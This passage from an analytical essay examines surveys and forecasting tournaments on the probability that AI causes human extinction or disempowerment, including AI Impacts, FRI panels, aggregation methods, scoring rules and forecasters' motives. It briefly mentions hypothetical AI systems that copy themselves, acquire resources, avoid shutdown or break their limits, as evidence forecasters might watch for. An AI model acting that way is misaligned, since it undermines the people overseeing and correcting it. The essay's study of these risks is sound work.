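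AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so the answers predate the summer 2026 incidents with AI agents. On the same question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when opinion has hardly changed. If 51 people answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if one person switches from 5% to 10%.

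The commentator Richard Hanania gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. Portfolio's figures support the 10% and 25%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio has no figure for the 25th percentile, so the 1% depends on Hanania's reading of the survey's chart.

Even a reliable median of 10% would not support Hubinger's estimate, which was of the chance that everyone dies within ten years. The survey question has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but never regain control. A researcher could answer 10% and still put the chance of extinction by 2036 at one in a thousand.

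### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different people different versions of its question. In 2023, the median answer was 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, twice the median for the general version about advances in AI. The narrower event can't be more likely, because any disaster caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by advances in AI. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

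Another version of the question added a 100-year limit, and the median answer was 5%, the same as with no limit. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

A separate question asked people to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the 2,704 respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That category would surely include permanent disempowerment, yet its mean is little more than half the 16.2% mean for the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. People seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to four others.

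Felton quotes the survey team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance, but Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in their abstract. The two phrases describe quite different shares of respondents because so many people answer exactly 10%. The abstract's wording must be right for the 51.4% figure, which can only belong to the version of the question with a median answer of 10%, since no more than half of a group can be above its own median.

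The largest known effect of this kind comes from the general public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, but one in 30 million, about 1.5 million times lower, among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest possible answer. AI researchers are more used to small numbers, but nobody knows how many of the researchers who answered "5%" seriously considered 0.05%.

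Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. RAI UK says this "suggests not" in answer to its title, which goes too far, because an open question shows which worry comes to mind first. As Portfolio points out, a person can consider an extreme risk more than negligible and still worry more about other problems from day to day. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern when they rated scenarios for the next thirty years. About 83% saw AI's help in spreading false information as a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

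In November 2026 the press reported a survey by the website Cybernews that some readers may have mistaken for the AI Impacts survey. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly two thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This can't be converted into a p(doom), because "plausible" has no agreed numerical value and a major risk may never lead to harm. Almost half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. This appears to be the Cybernews survey. Playtech reported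 that almost 40% favoured slowing, not counting those who favoured stopping.

### Who was asked, and who answered

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading people in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its upcoming attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Most of them had chosen this work because they thought the danger was serious, so we would expect high estimates. But they have also thought about the question for longer than almost anyone else, and the survey can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of selection.

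People who think the danger is imaginary rarely attend such meetings, and many of them decline to estimate a probability at all. The twelve video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026 have the same selection problem. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, and that those with something to say were the most likely to agree. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

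Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, show how far selection can go. They put the AI Impacts question to people who had come to Harvard for a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and asked them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before he spoke, the median of the 89 people who answered both times lay between 40% and 60%. After about an hour of talk, counterarguments and questions, it lay between 60% and 80%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. (The form offered seven ranges, of which the lowest was "under 5%". Kestin and Soares counted it as 2.5% when they worked out averages, so someone who shared the superforecasters' 0.38% would have counted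 as more than six times as worried.)

AI Impacts chose its sample more carefully, inviting everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, and about 10% were answered. After the team removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. As an illustration, suppose one in ten of the people invited answered, and 51% of those gave a risk of at least 10%. The share of all invitees who would give such an estimate could then be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 95%, if all of them would.

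Neither extreme is at all likely, but a large number of answers doesn't narrow that range. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the survey argues that people underrate it because they misunderstand its method. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Researchers who worry about AI might be keener to reply, or the most worried might be too busy. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. These staff know the newest systems best and also have the most money at stake.

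### Turning many answers into one

Suppose that five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The mean is

(0.1 + 0.4 + 3 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 12.7%,

and the median is 3%. A third method is the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used for the headline figure of 1.6%. First, convert each probability *p* into odds, p/(1 − p). This gives about 0.0010, 0.0040, 0.031, 0.11 and 1. Multiply them together, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and take the fifth root, because there are five experts. The result is odds of about 0.027, and converting those back gives

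0.027 / (1 + 0.027) ≈ 2.6%.

A journalist could therefore use the same five answers to report that experts see a risk of 13% or of 3%.

The methods are sensitive to different experts' answers. If the most worried expert moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 20.7% and the geometric figure to 4.0%. If the least worried moves from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean stays at 12.7% and the geometric figure falls to 0.7%. An answer of exactly zero would reduce the geometric figure to zero, whatever the other four answered. The median stays at 3% in every case, so one extreme answer can't distort it, but it also doesn't reflect how extreme that answer is.

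The mean is the right figure for a reader who thinks all five experts are equally likely to be right, but few readers will think that. Under the geometric method, a move from 1% down to 0.1% counts as much as a move from 1% up to about 9%. That suits people who think in powers of ten, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever gives the lowest estimate.

The medians for a set of outcomes also need not add up to 100%. In the AI Impacts question with five outcomes, each person's answers added up to 100%, and so do the means, but the medians add up to 75%. A set of medians may therefore describe a view that no one could consistently hold.

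### The tournament of 2022

Surveys usually collect people's first thoughts, but FRI wanted to know whether people's forecasts would converge if they had time, evidence and opponents to argue with. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. Over four months they made forecasts, read background material and argued in teams. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts.

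The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The gap was proportionally larger for earlier dates, with medians of 1.1% and 0.03% for 2050, and 0.02% and 0.0001% for 2030, a factor of 200. Few people changed their minds much, even though each side had months to hear the other's reasons. The newcomers at Harvard had moved much further in an hour, probably because they had no settled view to defend.

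The 3% comes from only 29 AI experts, and both medians conceal enormous disagreement within the groups. Some superforecasters answered zero. Among the rest, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of that range lies among numbers so small that nobody has any practice in telling them apart, and a person who writes one in a billion may mean only that the idea seems absurd. (On the tournament's short-run questions, neither group has since been clearly more accurate than the other.)

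### Sceptics and the concerned

In 2023 FRI tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.1% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all experts, gave a median of 25%. After long discussion, the concerned group's median had fallen to about 20%, and the sceptics' had barely changed.

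FRI asked both groups to look for questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found one, and the concerned would become less worried if they didn't. But by the participants' own figures, even this answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. They disagreed mostly about events after 2030, so evidence from the next few years will probably not change either group's estimates much.

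The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider class of outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics' 0.1% estimate therefore does not mean that they thought AI was harmless. Many of them evidently agreed that AI could go very badly wrong, but expected this to happen slowly or in ways that left survivors.

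*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reached a related conclusion from different material. The study used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and describe present AI systems similarly, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and what they say on air may not be what convinced them. Still, it is somewhat encouraging that the optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, because evidence can in principle settle those. Koçak and colleagues caution, however, that FRI's study produced little convergence after months of structured discussion.

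### The expert panel of 2026

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asking experts, superforecasters and the public new questions every few months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI. Under the definition in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million people, more than any event has killed, but billions could survive.

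The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. We can't tell from these figures whether superforecasters have grown more worried since 2022, because their 0.38% estimate that year was for extinction, a much narrower event.

The experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work. In the faster scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. By 2030, people will be able to see which scenario came closer.

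The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%, even though superforecasters worried less about a global catastrophe. Superforecasters seem to think that serious accidents are likely but seldom grow into catastrophes. Some panellists explained that they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before deaths approached 10% of humanity.

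A separate study shows how much the threshold for a catastrophe matters. In late 2025 researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. FRI's experts had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. But in the 2025 study, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy counted as a catastrophe. A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina would have qualified even if nobody had died. The two studies also surveyed different people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2025 study's own report, defines an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of harms from AI. In the recruitment channels researchers could track, 20% of those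 invited completed the survey.

A report can easily misstate what a forecast means, as an earlier one by FRI did. FRI had asked experts what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of the panel is quite different from the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid, the average answer would be 23%, even though all of them expected most of the panel to say it was not.

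### Agreement among language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word, five times at each setting. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024. Their estimates also varied far less than people's do. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause.

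The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 engineers who had separately inspected a bridge and all put its chance of collapse near 10%, because the models' answers don't come from any such inspection. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys, and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and suspects that they reflect an average of what humans have written.

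Statisticians have a way to express what such agreement is worth. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of *r*, then *n* answers reduce the error of the average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers would. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth 241/121, or about two independent opinions. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but it would have to be very small for the number of models to mean much.

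The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, or they may have absorbed more of the literature that describes it. The newer models' estimates were closer together than the older models' but no higher. Kauk warns that such systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. If their answers influence what people write, and developers train later models on that writing, the apparent consensus could also grow stronger.

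The formula also applies to people. AI researchers read many of the same books and talk to the same colleagues. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,489 answers from 2024 would be worth about ten independent ones, and so would a million answers. A larger survey shows more accurately what researchers think, but adds little evidence that they are right.

The spread of estimates among people shows that informed people can reach different numbers from the available evidence. Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" is too strong. If his lower quartile is correct, three quarters of the researchers put the risk at 1% or more, and few of them would board a flight with those odds of crashing. The spread isn't a margin of error, because a sound estimate could lie outside the range, and the middle isn't necessarily the best guess. The answers may not be equally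 good either, since one side may have reasoned better than the other, and counting opinions can't show which.

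## Checking forecasters' records and incentives

If one side has reasoned better than the other, its earlier predictions may also have been more accurate. Knight proposed checking the past predictions of people who judge unprecedented events, and researchers have since worked out how to score such records. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, though, so this test helps only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to questions about extinction.

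### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on about a fifth of the days when she gives a 20% chance of rain. But a well-calibrated forecast can still be of little use. Suppose it rains on two days out of ten. Clara gives a 20% chance of rain every day. Daniel gives a 50% chance on four days, including both wet ones, and 0% on the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Daniel's forecasts are more useful to someone deciding when to hang out the washing.

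The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Clara scores 0.8² = 0.64 on each wet day and 0.2² = 0.04 on each dry one, an average of 0.16. Daniel scores 0.25 on four days and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.10.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Clara averages −0.50 and Daniel −0.28. If it had rained on one of Daniel's 0% days, his Brier score for that day would have been 1, but his logarithmic penalty would have been infinite, and no later success could have made up for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and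 extremely low probabilities.

Under either score, a forecaster does best on average by stating what she really believes. If an event has a true probability *q* and she says *p*, the error adds an average of

(p − q)²

to her Brier score. Saying 50% when the truth is 20% costs 0.09 per question, which soon shows up in a long record. Saying 1% when the truth is far lower costs almost nothing.

### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

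The tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to extinction through AI, and superforecasters 0.38%, also included short-run questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of the tournament. At least for questions about the next few years, this counts against the journalist Amanda Shendruk's claim in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's.

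Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability that each gave to what then happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
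| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happens, so one surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. But the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were unrelated. Because the same general improvement in AI models lay behind all of them, the fair ratio is much smaller and may not be far above the ratio for a single question.

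An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

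These errors matter for forecasts of extinction to the extent that the danger depends on how fast AI improves. FRI's 2026 panel gave catastrophe a much higher probability in its fast scenario than in its slow one, so people who underestimate how fast AI will improve will probably put the risk lower than their own reasoning would if they had the speed right. However, many sceptics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it would then kill everyone, and an AI winning a mathematics medal has little bearing on that doubt.

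Both groups also made the opposite mistake, about green technology. They expected machines to capture several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. The typical individual forecaster did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, or that trends would continue. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. Someone who always predicts no disaster will score well on such questions until a disaster happens.

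The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that, if anyone were to rely on these estimates, they should give more weight to the superforecasters', because specialists tend to forecast worse than trained generalists. So far, the tournament results don't support favoring either the superforecasters or the AI experts. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the tournament could have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and risk estimates.

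Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since analysed predictions for 2025 from a more worried group of forecasters. Three quarters of the 421 people gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast for the top AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. They overestimated how well AI would do on a programming test and underestimated how well it would do on a hacking test. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about technology to reach about three times its actual level.

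This respectable record makes it hard to dismiss worried forecasters as people who exaggerate everything about AI. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so one year of good forecasts about benchmarks can't settle when such AI will arrive, let alone what it will do.

### Whether a record can expose exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no record, however long, could reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster says 1% about events whose true probability is 0.01%. By the formula above, her mistake costs her an average of

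(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

of Brier score per question. On a question where the right answer is 30%, luck alone decides whether she scores 0.49 or 0.09. The cost of her exaggeration disappears among differences thousands of times larger.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each answers a different set of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, for a 95% chance that F has the better record, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score. For comparison, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses a data set of 888,328 forecasts made by many people in a large geopolitical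 tournament.

The numbers are this large mainly because of two assumptions. F and G answer different questions, so one of them may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, because they give identical answers to 99% of them. By a rough calculation, the trillion then falls to about 80,000. And only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so nearly all of the effort goes into questions on which F and G agree. An examiner who suspects G can ask only about very unlikely events. If each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none of 300 unrelated events would happen is

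0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So if G says 1% three hundred times and nothing happens, he has probably been exaggerating.

A tournament could ask a few hundred questions, though finding that many unrelated and very unlikely events would take some work. Showing in the same way that 0.01% is too high would take about 30,000 questions. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives another reason for caution, since the most popular score for forecasts of quantities can't distinguish between forecasters who treat extreme outcomes differently. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that ordinary records are of little use for judging tiny probabilities, but "empirically undetectable" is too strong for a floor of 1%.

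Their argument applies much less to estimates of 10% or more. Saying 10% when the true probability is 0.01% adds a penalty of about 0.01 per question, a hundred times the penalty for saying 1%. Even on their own assumptions, the number of forecasts needed falls to about ten thousand with the logarithmic score. An examiner who asked only about very unlikely events would need 29, because if each event really had a 10% chance, the probability that none happened would be 0.9²⁹, just under 5%. A person who habitually gives remote possibilities a 10% chance would soon have a visibly bad record.

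A person can be well calibrated about elections and oil prices and still exaggerate the danger from AI, and asking more questions about elections would not reveal the exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is good at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. This is the better objection to Hubinger's 10% estimate, and it applies equally to a sceptic with an excellent record who estimates 0.001%.

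Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates. The logarithmic score does treat underestimates and overestimates of rare events differently, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows for events with a true probability of 0.1%. Saying 0.01% when the truth is 1% is penalised about four times as heavily as saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. This overstates the effect, because she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range, as they say in a footnote. If she thinks 0.01% and 3% are equally likely to be right, she should say about 1.5%. That is well above the lower figure, but it is hardly an exaggeration, because it is also the price at which she would break even on a series of bets.

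*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. Part of the reason is that an estimate near zero has far more room to be too high than too low. This is a good reason to suspect that many estimates of 1% for strange events are too high. But this is only a tendency, and the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3% for the olympiad medal was probably too low.

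### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

A tournament can't pay people in 2100 for forecasts they made in 2022. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a reward that can be paid sooner. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be roughly accurate, the best way to match its median is to try to be accurate too.

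To test this, they asked 1,284 people online to predict things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, a second group that prizes would go to those closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which scored the whole range each person gave, the people who predicted the panel's answers did slightly worse than those who predicted the outcomes.

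*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite the method, since participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel and not each other's. The difference matters a great deal for AI because the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict events that everyone would observe within the month, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well was also tracking real events. In a tournament about extinction, neither team's forecasts are ever checked against an outcome.

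Without that check, forecasters can win with any answer they share. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters who must guess how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero without doing any work, they match and collect the prize. To rule this out, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster is known to work hard, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The second assumption fails for AI catastrophe, because capable people worked on the question for months in 2022 and their estimates remained far apart. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters can now easily copy the published medians, so later estimates could move closer together without anyone having learned anything.

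The method also discourages people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has read an important but obscure report gains nothing from it if the other team has not seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find such things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That argument works for a document in a foreign language but not for confidential test results at an AI company, where an employee who had seen alarming results would do best to forecast as if she hadn't.

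For AI catastrophe, the method would need teams with access to the same evidence, no published figure to copy, and some reason to think that careful work leads towards one answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly and that the gains from their own approach may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Such gains would still be useful for judging a safety rule, but Hubinger's ten-year horizon and the tournament's horizon of 2100 are both beyond that period.

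### Weighting experts by test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a different way to test experts without waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. Scientists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea and how dangerous volcanoes are. Before experts answer the real question, they answer "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*).

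With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find one true answer below her lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. A statistical test gives her a calibration score, which is higher the more easily chance could explain any departure from those counts. If her counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, the score is about 0.62. If they are 5, 5, 5 and 5, because her ranges are much too narrow, it is about 0.0001. The organiser multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. If two experts had these calibration scores and about equally narrow ranges, the second would have almost no influence on the combined answer.

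Cooke's method beat a simple average in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fair test would score the method on seed questions that had not set the weights. The method also needs enough seed questions, probably more than ten according to a critic cited by *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and each one takes up the experts' time.

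The seed questions should also be unrelated, because one surprise that affects many of them can make every expert look bad. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of seed questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones. The four results from the 2022 tournament suggest that questions about AI benchmarks would be strongly correlated.

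Seeds must also test the same kind of judgement as the real question. Good seeds exist for the early steps towards a catastrophe, such as how often agents break their limits or how fast models improve, but the sharpest disagreements are about whether people could regain control afterwards. An organiser could ask how quickly companies and governments contained past accidents whose details the experts don't know. That would test the experts' judgement of institutions, but no seed can test their judgement of how a superintelligent system would behave.

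In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to views about extinction, so giving the accurate participants more weight would probably have left the combined estimate about the same. This gives a rough idea of what weighting by performance would achieve at present.

### Motives and selection

If forecasters' records can't show whom to trust, people look at their motives. Shendruk argues that Hubinger's number rests on his reputation, not on data, and that when people in the industry warn of extinction, somebody usually benefits from the hype. A product that might end the world sounds powerful. Talk of extinction can also distract people from the harms AI is causing now and from who profits from them.

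Companies also have reasons to play the danger down, because a product that might kill its users is hard to sell and invites regulation. Huang, who gives extinction by 2030 virtually no chance, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers. Commercial interest is a poor guide to whether an estimate is right, since it can explain a high or a low one equally well after the fact. It also can't explain all of the warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are independent of the industry.

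A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose employees who have seen good evidence of danger would warn the public 60% of the time, and those who have not would do so 15% of the time. A warning is then four times as likely from an employee who has seen such evidence, so listeners should give it some weight. If the hope of publicity raises the 15% to 60%, a warning is equally likely either way, and listeners should neither raise nor lower their earlier estimate of the danger. Motives matter only where listeners have to take someone's word, so they matter more for Hubinger's 10% than for Carlsmith's 5%, whose premises a reader can check.

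Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic before accusing the AI companies of gambling with lives. Someone who has left a leading AI company has less to gain from making its products sound powerful, so his resignation is fairly good evidence that he means what he says, although leaving can also bring attention and approval from people who share his fears. It is weaker evidence that he is right. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that Coxon and Hubinger each have less than a decade of professional experience. But Hinton and Bengio each have several decades and are also worried, while LeCun, who is about as senior, is not.

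Selection can distort a group's estimates even when every member is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will more readily believe it could be disastrous. They add that in the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Someone there who came to think the risk was 0.1% might lose friends and a reason to do the job.

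They suspect a similar bias among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. The tournament results don't fit this very well, since the superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts did. The overlap may still have raised the superforecasters' estimates above what other skilled forecasters would have given.

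Selection can push estimates down too. Researchers who become convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, leaving less worried people in the laboratories. Other experts may give low estimates because they have hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Group identity can also push estimates down, since an engineer whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" has a reason not to sound like one.

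Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave aside the reasons this could happen because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding whether a government should act. But it would make an estimate of the risk too low, because it corrects errors in only one direction.

Surveys also miss people who don't reply or who decline to give a number. Organisers could find out how much this matters by paying a random sample of a few hundred people who didn't reply well enough to get them to answer. If their estimates resembled those of the people who replied the first time, critics could drop the complaint about low response rates.

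## Stating ignorance separately from probability

Even if everyone answered a survey, the results would not show how much each person knew. A researcher who has studied AI agents for years can answer 10%, and so can someone who has barely thought about them and picks a round number.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that people care whether they know the odds. He described two urns of 100 balls, where each ball is red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix. A player wins $100 if she draws a ball of the winning colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they give red a 50% chance in both. Yet most would rather draw from the urn with the known mix, whether the winning colour is red or black.

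No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins seems to think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If she also prefers the known urn when black wins, she seems to think the same about black. The two chances would then add up to less than 100%, although every ball is red or black. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, and a minority of people preferred the unknown urn. But several decision theorists, including Savage, kept their preferences after he pointed out the contradiction, even though Savage's own rules for rational choice forbid them.

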